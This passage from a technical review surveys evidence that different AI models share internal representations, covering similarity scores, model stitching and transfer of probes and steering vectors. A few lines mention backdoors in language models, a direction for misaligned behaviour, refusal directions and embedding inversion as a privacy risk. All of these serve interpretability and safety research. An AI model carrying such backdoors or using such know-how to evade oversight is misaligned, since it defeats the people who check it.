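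Ognev and colleagues measured part of the effect in a smaller, earlier version of the experiment by removing the reward for reconstructing other models. The median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, although the models still had to select latents together. Each model's reconstruction of its own hidden states hardly changed, so an SAE can evidently describe a model about equally well whether or not its latents match those of other models. Several dictionaries fit the same model, and the training method has to favor the shared one.

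They also ran several checks on whether the agreement was artificial:

- **Known concepts.** They built three artificial models containing 512 known concepts. The shared dictionary recovered these as well as separate SAEs with free matching did. When the artificial models had nothing in common, recovery collapsed.
- **Chance.** Shuffling latents among others with similar frequency brought the correlation down to about zero.
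- **Other text.** On Wikipedia, which they had not used to train the dictionary, the median correlation was 0.72.
- **Linear maps.** A linear map between two models' hidden states explained 61% of the variation on average. Going through an early version of the dictionary explained 73%, and it did better for every pair of models.

The frozen dictionary is the best of the controls, because the new model has no influence on which latents exist. The new model's encoder still learns from the original models' selections, much as a large set of probes would, but it can't extract information that the hidden states don't contain. If the new model had represented quite different things, its encoder could not have reproduced the other models' latents so closely while also allowing the dictionary to reconstruct the new model's hidden states. Attaching a network with random weights to the same dictionary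 would show how much of this agreement depends on learned features.

None of these checks measures how many features the models don't share. Jiralerspong and Bricken showed that joint training favours shared latents. Rare model-specific features could also be missing from the dictionary with little effect on reconstruction. Ognev and colleagues found only 24 latents that were clearly active in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. This low count is more likely due to the method than to a real absence of differences.

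Ognev and colleagues treat the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as background and conclude only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested. Those models were small and processed English text, and the main results come from one layer of each. For the data-constraint argument, this is good evidence that four separately trained models represent much of the same information in forms that one set of latents can describe. It is weaker evidence that those latents are the models' own natural units, because the dictionary's training influenced which latents it learned.

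### Models with no vocabulary in common

These language models all learned from similar text, or at least text in the same languages, so their shared latents could reflect that text rather than the world.

*Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes a test that would separate these explanations better. Zhou and Salhan plan to use Goldfish, a collection of small language models for 350 languages. The models have the same architecture, but each was trained on a single language, and they share no parameters or vocabulary. Zhou and Salhan would train an SAE on every layer of each model, run the models on translations of the same sentences, and pair latents that are active on the same sentences. They would then compare these matches with matches from shuffled sentences and check whether latents match better between related languages.

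The proposal contains no results yet. Zhou and Salhan expect to find latents for punctuation, numerals and similar markers in every language. Such matches would add little evidence, since many writing systems use the same digits and punctuation. Matching latents for months, emotions or family relationships across unrelated languages would be much stronger evidence that models learn the same features because of the world rather than because they trained on the same text.

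## Overall similarity scores and the dispute over what converges

Comparing latents requires an SAE for each model, or one trained on both, and a way to match latents between the models. Researchers can compute a similarity score for the whole representation space without either, as long as both models process the same set of items. The items can take different forms, so researchers can even compare a language model that reads captions with a vision model that receives the matching photographs. Such comparisons supplied much of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but in 2026 several research groups disputed what the scores show.

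### How CKA and mKNN work

For CKA, we take each model separately, subtract its average hidden state, and compute the dot product of every pair of hidden states. This gives one table of numbers for each model, K and L. The usual version, linear CKA, is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating a model's hidden states or enlarging them all equally doesn't change the score, but stretching them in one direction does.

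For mKNN, we list each input's k nearest neighbours in both models and count how many are on both lists. If Nᴬ(i) and Nᴮ(i) are the lists for input i, and there are n inputs,

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k.

The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose two models each place six months along a line:

| | Dec | Jan | Feb | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
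| Model B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 |

Both models separate winter from summer, so CKA is 0.97. But each month's nearest neighbour differs between the models, so mKNN with k = 1 is 0. mKNN can also be high when CKA is low. If one model places three tight pairs of words near 0, 10 and 100, and the other places the same pairs near 0, 100 and 10, mKNN is 1 and CKA is about 0.11.

### The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

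Huh and colleagues relied mainly on mKNN. They first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on more tasks in a standard vision benchmark were more similar to one another than weaker models were.

They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions, using k = 10 nearest neighbours. For each pair of models, they reported the highest score across all pairs of layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Agreement was higher for CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, but fell when CLIP was trained further on image classification.

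However, the scores reached only about 0.16. This means that, on average, between one and two of the ten images nearest to a given image also had captions among the ten nearest to its caption. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or reflected major differences. More detailed captions raised the score, so some of the gap probably comes from what captions leave out.

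CKA gave less support. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out that Huh and colleagues themselves reported only a "very weak trend" with that score.

### What unrelated models would score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the hidden states are unrelated. One cause is width, the number of neurons in a layer.

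Suppose the hidden states of two models are pure noise. Each model has d neurons, all independent with variance 1, and we test n inputs. The numerator of CKA is then proportional to the sum of the squared sample covariances between each neuron in one model and each neuron in the other. Each sample covariance is zero on average, but its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d² pairs, so the sum is about d²/(n − 1).

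The bottom of the formula uses the same sum within each model. Each neuron's covariance with itself contributes about 1, and chance covariances between different neurons contribute the rest, which gives about d + d²/(n − 1). Therefore

CKA ≈ [d²/(n − 1)] / [d + d²/(n − 1)] = d / (d + n − 1).

If the width is n − 1, the numerator is n − 1 and the denominator is 2(n − 1), so two models with nothing in common score about 0.5. With 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs, two such models score 0.80. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the score expected by chance, but not to zero.

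The chance level for mKNN is k/(n − 1) regardless of width, because each of the n − 1 other inputs is equally likely to be on a random list of k neighbors. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 0.01.

The other cause is depth. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of 768 chance scores is usually well above their average. Deeper models have more pairs, so their maximum score tends to be higher.

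#### The shuffling correction

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what the same models score when the inputs don't correspond:

1. Pair each image with a random caption, using the same shuffle for every layer.
2. Compute the score for all pairs of layers and keep the highest, as with the real captions.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold τ that about 95% of the results do not exceed.
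4. Replace the real score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ.

A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, for example.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using Huh and colleagues' images. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Other whole-space measures also lost most of their trend, but mKNN's correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to short distances showed no agreement after correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

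The correction shows whether a score exceeds chance, but no independent scale exists for judging how much similarity a corrected score of 0.2 represents. Gröger and colleagues therefore describe their result as a lack of evidence for global convergence rather than proof against it.

### Larger test sets and better captions

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 images are the nearest 1%, which is not very local. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that two models can agree on such neighbours because the set contains nothing closer. If the set has only two cars, both models may match them to each other. With a million images, the vision model may match a car to one in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car.

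Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the original 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With k = 10, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million images. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so models can agree on close neighbours at that scale. When k was set to 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language models remained stable as the collection grew. They interpret this to mean that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

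They also tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the original study. When they measured capability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newest models no longer followed the upward trend. With measures closer to next-word prediction, the trend partly continued.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace part of this weakening to the captions. Wikipedia captions are short and often describe little of what the image shows. On a dataset with careful human descriptions, 21 language models' agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with their scores on a general knowledge test. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so quality seems to matter more than length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test, which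 makes sense if photographs contain little information about arithmetic.

Better captions also raised the scores, from a peak of 0.143 on Wikipedia to above 0.3. That is higher than the agreement between CLIP's own image and text representations, but well below the roughly 0.5 that two models of the same kind reach. Koepke and colleagues found a similar limit when they lengthened captions for ImageNet photographs. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words and stayed below the level between two vision models. The two studies are compatible, because more capable language models may agree more with vision models without approaching full agreement.

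### Relations versus distances

Gröger and colleagues' comparison changed two things at once, because mKNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences.

For a global score that ignores distances, they used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For n inputs, the tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of them that appear in both models' trees. After the same shuffling correction, this score rose with capability much as mKNN did. Across the 204 pairs of models, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

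You and colleagues then gave less credit to a shared neighbour or link if the two models disagreed about its length. After rescaling each model's distances, they multiplied each match by

exp(−|log Dᴬ − log Dᴮ| / τ),

where D is the length in each model and τ (here a tolerance, not the threshold above) sets how much disagreement to allow. If the lengths differ by 10%, the match keeps 91% of its credit when τ is 1 and 39% when τ is 0.1.

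| Tolerance τ | Share of mKNN kept | Share of tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this fall is automatic, since a stricter rule can only lower the score. The trend with capability also flattened, at about the same rate for both scores, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

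### Whether global convergence has been ruled out

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies reach different conclusions partly because their tests differ in strength. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every list of neighbours and on the spanning tree, but the reverse is not true. Huh and colleagues' theory predicts the strongest kind of agreement, but their main evidence, mKNN, tests one of the weakest.

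Shi and colleagues also question the global score that You and colleagues introduced, which compares minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they tested, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared, so the score mostly repeats mKNN with k = 1. The number of other shared links exceeded chance but showed no clear trend with model size.

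Their objection to the shuffling correction is more technical. For any two layers, the average CKA after shuffling is exactly

√(PᴬPᴮ) / (n − 1),

where P is a layer's *effective dimension*. P is 1 if all the hidden states vary along a single line and 100 if they vary equally along 100 directions. Two layers with an effective dimension of 100 would score about 0.1 by chance on 1,024 inputs.

When researchers report the highest score across all pairs of layers, the correction's threshold tends to depend on the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that produced the score. Suppose the best raw CKA rises from 0.50 in a small model to 0.60 in a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.45. The corrected score falls from 0.38 to 0.27 even though raw agreement rose. The chance level for the best-matching layers may have been much lower than the threshold.

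Shi and colleagues saw this in real models. In the table, 1 means CKA always rose with model size within a family, and −1 means it always fell.

| Language model family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared fixed layers instead (the middle or the last), the corrected trend kept the same direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, but their evidence is also thin, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends come from three model sizes each, and larger models in these families are also deeper and wider.

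Even the mKNN trend is less robust than the other studies suggest. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before normalising the hidden states. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the trend for the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed from 0.84 to −0.92.

Shi and colleagues object that, with a fixed k, Koepke and colleagues' larger collections test agreement at a finer scale, so a falling score doesn't mean that agreement at the original scale has disappeared. Koepke and colleagues largely agree, and the remaining disagreement is about which scale matters. Full convergence would require agreement at every scale. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that learners' representations would match after a rotation under idealised conditions, but the models tested to date are far from that.

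Shi and colleagues tested whether vision and language models order all distances between inputs the same way and differ only in how they stretch them. They looked for a single rising curve that would convert one model's distances into the other's. Compared with a straight line, the best curve explained at most about an additional 0.1% of the mismatch. The models therefore differ in which pairs of inputs they place further apart, not just in scale.

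### Untrained models and problems that models fail

Shuffling removes agreement due to chance, but two models can also agree on real inputs without having learned anything similar. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between versions with random weights. A neighbour score was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592).

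Usama and Chang attribute the high scores of untrained models to their shared architecture. The inputs probably contribute too, as they did in Chen and Bonner's untrained image networks. A high CKA between two trained language models is therefore weak evidence of shared learning unless researchers also report the score for untrained ones. Training lowers the scores, but this doesn't mean that models learn different features, because an untrained network can score highly without representing anything as abstract as a month.

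Agreement was also higher on problems that most models got wrong. CKA was 0.897 for problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 for those that at least ten solved. Both figures may exceed 0.612 partly because each covers only about 200 problems, and CKA's chance level rises as the number of inputs falls. The two groups are similar in size, however, so this effect is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

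The pattern varied by subject. The gap was 0.110 in science and 0.084 for questions about common misconceptions, but only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics the gap reversed, with CKA at 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems, models spread their attention over the whole text instead of focusing on particular words, which makes their hidden states more alike. Attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, but this is a correlation. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics differs because there are few correct ways to do a calculation.

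They also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process input should transfer, while findings about later reasoning probably won't.

A low CKA in late layers is not enough to support that conclusion, because stretching can lower CKA even when a linear map could undo it. When Roeder and colleagues used linear maps to compare GPT-2 models, the final layer matched best.

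### What a score for the whole space reveals about one feature

CKA depends mostly on the directions in which hidden states vary most. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, three broad directions accounted for 80% of its weight. A feature that matters for safety may therefore contribute almost nothing to the score. Suppose two models' hidden states each vary equally along 100 independent directions, 99 of which they share. The remaining direction represents deception in one model and something unrelated in the other. CKA is 0.99. If those two unshared directions each have only a tenth of the variance of the others, CKA is 0.9999. mKNN has a similar limitation, because a feature that is active on one input in a thousand hardly affects an average over all inputs.

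A low score doesn't show that a feature is missing, either. Picozzi stretched language models' hidden states in random ways that left the outputs unchanged. The similarity scores fell steadily, but retrained linear probes could still recover the same information.

Two models can also share a small part of their spaces and differ in the rest. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 of the 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions in a language model's hidden states were enough to capture most of its agreement with a vision model. A feature in the shared part might transfer well despite a low overall similarity score.

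*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes a link between these scores and individual features. It treats a hidden state as a sum of the input's attributes, each with its own direction and strength, plus noise. If two models detect the same attributes but give them different strengths, inputs that share many attributes will be close together in both models, but the exact distances will differ. This would explain why models agree more on which inputs are neighbours than on how far apart inputs are.

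To test the idea, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy trained an SAE on each of 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models. Models usually agreed more on which inputs were neighbours when compared by their SAE latents than by their original hidden states, especially when the models were of different kinds. This fits the view that models share features but weight them differently. However, the study compared whole sets of latents, so it did not establish that any particular latent had a counterpart in another model.

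They also compared how text models represent individual English words. Agreement between models was highest for common words and fell steadily as words became rarer, even when they compared only words of the same type or words that were a single token in every model. A score computed on ordinary text therefore tends to overstate how similarly two models represent rare concepts.

The choice of inputs matters for the same reason. A high score on a mixture of recipes, legal documents and computer code may show only that both models can tell these apart. To study deception, the inputs need to be alike in topic, length and style but differ in whether someone is being deceived. Even then, a high score would not identify the direction that represents deception in either model, or show that either model uses it.

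## Moving representations, steering vectors and probes from one model to another

A similarity score doesn't show whether one model could use another's hidden states, so researchers test this by transplanting a hidden state, steering vector or probe from a *donor* model into a *recipient* model. They translate it into the recipient's coordinates and check whether it still works. Transplanting a hidden state or steering vector is a more demanding test than transplanting a probe, because the recipient's later layers have to respond correctly to the hidden state or vector, while a probe only has to read the recipient's hidden states.

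### Joining two networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the oldest version of this test, *model stitching*, in 2015. An input passes through the donor's early layers, then a simple connecting layer, then the recipient's later layers. They found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed the method into a measurement. They froze both networks, trained only the connecting layer, and calculated

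stitching penalty = error of the joined network − error of the recipient alone.

The connecting layer was linear because a more powerful one could have learned the task by itself. In a control test, donors with random weights gave a high penalty, especially at later layers.

Image networks that differed only in seed could be stitched together at any layer with a loss of at most about three percentage points of accuracy, although CKA scores sometimes indicated that the same layers were completely different. The two methods can disagree because CKA counts every direction in which hidden states vary. If we append 1,000 random numbers to each of a network's hidden states, CKA falls, but a connecting layer can discard those numbers. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. When Bansal and colleagues gave a weaker network the early layers of one trained on more data,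 its accuracy improved.

However, training the connecting layer on the task makes the test easier to pass, because the layer can produce any hidden state that leads to the right answer, even one unlike anything the recipient's later layers normally receive. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, 2025) instead used pairs of language models from the same family and trained linear maps plus a shift to reproduce the recipient's own hidden states.

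When a linear map fed GPT-2 Small's hidden states into the later layers of GPT-2 Medium, the joined model's loss was 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 Small's own loss of 3.07. GPT-2 Medium's own loss was 2.77. Joining Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B worked less well; the loss was 3.28, against 2.52 and 2.36 for the two models alone. A linear map can therefore lose much of the information the later layers require, even between models in the same family.

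*Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for attention. A transformer stores keys and values for the text it has already processed, and the paper translates this cache from one model to another. Linear maps fitted on 500 passages of 1,024 tokens each preserved 73% to 98% of the recipient's accuracy in four pairs of models, but accuracy fell sharply in two other pairs. A nonlinear map recovered some of the loss, which suggests the models in those two pairs shared information that a linear map couldn't translate.

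### Translation without matched examples

Fitting any of these maps requires running both models on the same text. Moschella and colleagues (2022) introduced a method that doesn't require fitting a map, but it still needs shared inputs. Their *relative representations* describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs. "August" might become a list that starts with 0.9 for "July" and 0.2 for "February". If one model is a rotated copy of the other, both produce the same lists, so a component trained on one model's lists can work with the other's.

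Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated *text embeddings* between models without any matched examples. A text embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole passage. The translation went through a shared intermediate space, and the resulting vectors were close to the receiving model's own, even when the models had different architectures and training data. This creates a security risk, because someone who steals a database of embeddings could learn about the original documents without access to the model that made the embeddings.

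The method has to match two clouds of points by shape alone, as we could match two unlabelled maps of the same country by the arrangement of the towns. This works only if the shapes are irregular. If the twelve months were spaced evenly around a circle, the circle would look the same after a turn of one month, so its shape could not distinguish January from February. The method's success at translation is good evidence that embedding models share a detailed arrangement of texts. But developers train these models to place texts with similar meanings close together, so the result may not extend to the middle layers of ordinary language models.

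How similar two models' representations are also depends on what the models were trained to do. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* compares next-word prediction with an objective that uses two descriptions of the same scene. Models trained with the second objective reached the same agreement with image models using 42 times fewer training samples. A text model trained this way, with only 109 million parameters, agreed with image models better than any language model in the comparison, including one with 72 billion. A single rotation was enough to connect this model to a separately trained image encoder and produce captions, and the rotation could be found without matched images and captions.

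### Swapping France for Germany

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether one language model, the recipient, could use another model's representations of facts. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", the recipient normally answers "Berlin". The researchers took the hidden state at the word "France" from the other model, the donor, translated it, and replaced the recipient's hidden state at "Germany" with the result. The recipient then answered "Paris".

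They changed only this one hidden state. Recalling a fact seems to work somewhat like looking up an entry in a table. The early and middle layers build a representation of the subject, which the researchers call a *key*, and later layers use it to retrieve the answer. The recipient's later layers therefore have to retrieve the answer using a key that another model built.

The translation is a rotation and a single change of scale. If z<sub>A</sub> is the donor's key, and μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>B</sub> are the two models' average keys, the translated key is

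μ<sub>B</sub> + sR(z<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>A</sub>).

R is the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that best lines up the two models' keys for the same facts, and s is the ratio of the recipient's overall spread to the donor's. Suppose the donor's average key is (2, 1) and its key for France is (5, 1), so the difference is (3, 0). If R is a quarter turn anticlockwise and s is 2, this becomes (0, 6). Adding the recipient's average, say (10, 10), gives (10, 16). When the models have different numbers of dimensions, R also moves the keys into a larger or smaller space.

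Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models in eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Their 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as a country's capital or a book's author. They fitted each map on fewer than 5,000 facts and tested it on subjects not used for fitting. The translated key produced the donor's answer in a median of 41% of cases. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%.

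Even the recipient's own key for France changed the answer only 55% of the time, probably because other parts of the recipient had already processed the word "Germany". A key from another model, at 41%, was therefore about three-quarters as effective. Model family made little difference, with a median of 43% for the nine pairs within a family and 40% for the eleven pairs across families.

For these keys, maps that could stretch the space as well as rotate it rarely did better than the rotation. Ridge regression, which fits a general linear map with a penalty on large weights, beat the rotation in one pair and did worse in 11. It tends to shrink its predictions towards the average. After the researchers corrected the scale of the predictions, it did better in four pairs and worse in three. A small neural network also beat the rotation in only one pair.

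Two further tests suggest that the models share one structure, rather than each pair having its own coincidences:

- **Chains.** Translating a key from model A to B and then from B to C preserved a median of 99% of the accuracy of translating directly from A to C. If each map had relied on quirks of its own pair, we would expect more errors to build up.
- **Fewer dimensions.** Rotations that used only the 256 strongest directions in each model kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. Most of the transferable information is therefore in a small part of the space.

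Transplanting a translated key also recovered 18% of the facts that recipients seemed to store but could not recall. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that some failures of recall come from a poor key rather than missing knowledge. But a donor's hidden state at "France" might already contain information about Paris, in which case the recipient would be getting the answer from the transplant instead of retrieving it from its own stored knowledge.

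#### What the swap leaves open

This is stronger evidence than a high CKA or mKNN score, because the recipient's behaviour changed in the predicted way. The result is also compatible with You and colleagues' finding that models disagree about distances, because the rotation only has to place each key close enough for the recipient to retrieve the right answer.

However, the experiment covers only facts that pair a named subject with a short answer. The researchers measured transfer only on facts that both models could recall, which excludes the cases where the models' knowledge differs most. They also chose the donor and recipient layers that worked best on a validation set. This is legitimate because they reported results on separate test facts, but accuracy at an arbitrary pair of layers would probably be lower. The experiment did not test abstract concepts such as deception, which have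 no single word where a researcher could make the swap.

Two days later, the AI researcher Andrew Trask drew a much broader conclusion in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (2026). Trask wrote that "neural networks are converging on the same neurons" and that new training runs might be recreating 99.99% of what earlier ones had learned, and inferred from this that AI capabilities will probably plateau and that interpretability is probably solvable.

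The swap doesn't support Trask's claim about neurons, which requires models to match neuron by neuron (Sense 4). Cheng and colleagues moved whole hidden states and had to rotate them, so their result is a match after rotation (Sense 3). If the models had the same neurons, reordering them would have been enough. Gurnee and colleagues found few matching neurons even among GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed.

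None of the measurements corresponds to Trask's 99.99% either, and the experiment included only language models. Moving a hidden state also doesn't show what its parts represent. The researchers could move a representation of France from one model to another without knowing which directions represent the country's capital, language or location.

### Steering vectors and the need for controls

For interpretability, the more practical question is whether a tool built for one model works in another. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between models with up to three billion parameters. Some vectors made the models refuse requests, and others removed *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They trained each map on data from the task itself. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*,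 Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that one linear map could transfer steering vectors for several concepts, and that vectors from smaller models could control larger ones.

Later studies are a reason for caution. Syed (2026) mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The mapped direction changed the recipient models' behaviour, which would have looked like a success without a control, but random directions changed it about as much.

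Agarwal's *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026) tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models and reported that transfer worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters. The margins were small. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), translated vectors had an effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the recipients' own vectors and 65.7% for a baseline. These figures don't show that translated vectors work better than the recipients' own, because the difference was not statistically significant and Agarwal had chosen the best steering strength for each pair.

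Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran a larger test with better controls, on 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They transferred three tools:

- a *refusal direction*, the difference between a model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, which makes the model refuse harmless requests when added to its hidden states
- a *correctness direction*, which scores the possible answers to a multiple-choice question
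- a *sentiment probe*, which separates positive reviews from negative ones.

They built each tool in the donor model from labelled examples, then used ridge regression on unlabelled prompts to fit a linear map. *Recovery* is the transferred tool's effect divided by the effect of the recipient's own tool. If the recipient's own direction raises the refusal rate from 0% to 80% and the transferred one raises it from 0% to 40%, recovery is 50%.

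| Data used to fit the map | Refusal: recovery | Science questions: recovery | Common misconceptions: recovery | Sentiment: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the tool is used on | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

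The recipients' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so this transfer was specific, unlike Syed's. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions was enough to recover the full refusal effect on average, though the worst of 500 such runs recovered 44%. Model size hardly mattered, as a direction from Llama 3.2 1B worked in Llama 3.1 70B with 101% recovery.

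#### Why the map's data matters

Ridge regression learns little about directions in which its training data barely varies. If the donor's hidden states have a total squared spread of v along some direction, the map keeps a fraction

v / (v + λ)

of anything that points that way, where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a direction with a spread of 9 keeps 90% of its length, and one with no spread disappears. Armstrong and colleagues define a tool's *coverage*, c, as the length that remains after this shrinking, divided by its original length. If the two models really do correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the angle θ between the transferred tool and the recipient's own, averaged over noise, satisfies

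sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²).

The factor κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. Suppose κ is 1 and a tool points equally along two directions, one well covered and the other not covered at all. Then its coverage c is about 0.71, and the transferred tool can be off by up to 45 degrees. If c is 0.995, the tool is off by less than 6 degrees.

In the experiments, refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4%. Researchers can compute coverage without labels from the recipient, so low coverage is a useful warning before they rely on a transferred tool. They can't use coverage to pick the best donor, though, because it was unrelated to how well refusal transferred among maps fitted on the same ordinary questions.

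The result for science questions shows that a dataset can easily miss the relevant states. The 5,400 ordinary questions included 600 from the same science test, but without any answers. The correctness direction applies to hidden states that follow both a question and a proposed answer, and the map had never been fitted on such states.

The same problem explains why a map can look accurate on one type of question and be useless on another. Armstrong and colleagues reported this failure in an earlier paper, *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026). Maps fitted on one type of question explained 48% of the variation in the recipient's hidden states for new questions of that type, but on other types they did worse than always predicting the average state. A single map fitted on all nine types did about as well on each type as the map fitted on that type alone.

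#### What a successful transfer shows

The 102% for refusal is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it looks, because the map had already learned where the recipient places harmful and harmless prompts. If the donor separates the two kinds of prompt at all, a good map will reproduce the difference between the recipient's averages for them, which is how the recipient's own refusal direction is defined. Armstrong and colleagues also found that a direction built in the recipient from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%, so the transfer saves no work. The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence, since the researchers didn't choose those questions to separate harmful from harmless requests.

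The correctness direction is a better demonstration because the distinction between right and wrong answers had to come from the donor. To fit the map, the researchers gave both models possible answers without marking which were right. On science questions, the strongest direction in the recipient's hidden states for the same material did worse than the recipient's ordinary answers, while the transferred direction recovered 88%. The transferred direction was about as useful as 25 labelled questions in the recipient. This saves some labelling, but the benefit is modest for concepts that are easy to label.

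Moving any of these tools to another model requires access to the recipient's hidden states. A researcher can't apply a refusal direction from an open model to a closed commercial model, or fit the map between the two models' hidden states. The researcher also needs to know which prompts the tool is for. This is easy for refusal and much harder for deception, because we may not know which situations would lead a model to deceive.

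### Probes and dictionaries

In other studies, probes transferred with partial success. Picozzi trained a linear probe on one model to sort text into eight categories of meaning. Its accuracy was 0.72 on that model and 0.66 on other models, compared with 0.125 for guessing. Chen and colleagues found that a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on translated hidden states from Pythia-160M as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself.

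Their results for steering were more mixed. They transferred vectors that make Gemma 2 models answer in another European language. The transferred vectors worked about as well as the recipient model's own for some languages but hardly worked for others. Transfer tended to be better for more common languages, just as models agree more about common words than rare ones. Vectors that make models follow formatting instructions transferred less well.

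A linear map can also transfer a whole SAE between models. Chen and colleagues mapped a larger model's hidden states into a small model's space, applied the small model's SAE, and mapped the result back. In the Gemma pair, this left 21% to 42% of the variation unexplained, much worse than an SAE trained on the larger model. However, using the transferred SAE as a starting point for training on the larger model reduced the computation needed by 30% to 50% in the Pythia models.

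They also asked which latents transferred best between two GPT-2 models. They called a latent *structural* if it stayed active after another model changed a sentence's content but kept its structure. One example would be a latent for the last comma in a list. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while latents for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Even a successful transfer could change a latent's role. One latent in GPT-2 Small switched off an attention head, but its transferred version in GPT-2 Medium switched one head off and another on.

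### After further training

A fine-tuned model's activations usually keep roughly the same coordinates as its parent's, so a researcher may be able to reuse a probe or steering vector without mapping it from one model to the other. But further training can change what a probe detects or how the model responds to a steering vector.

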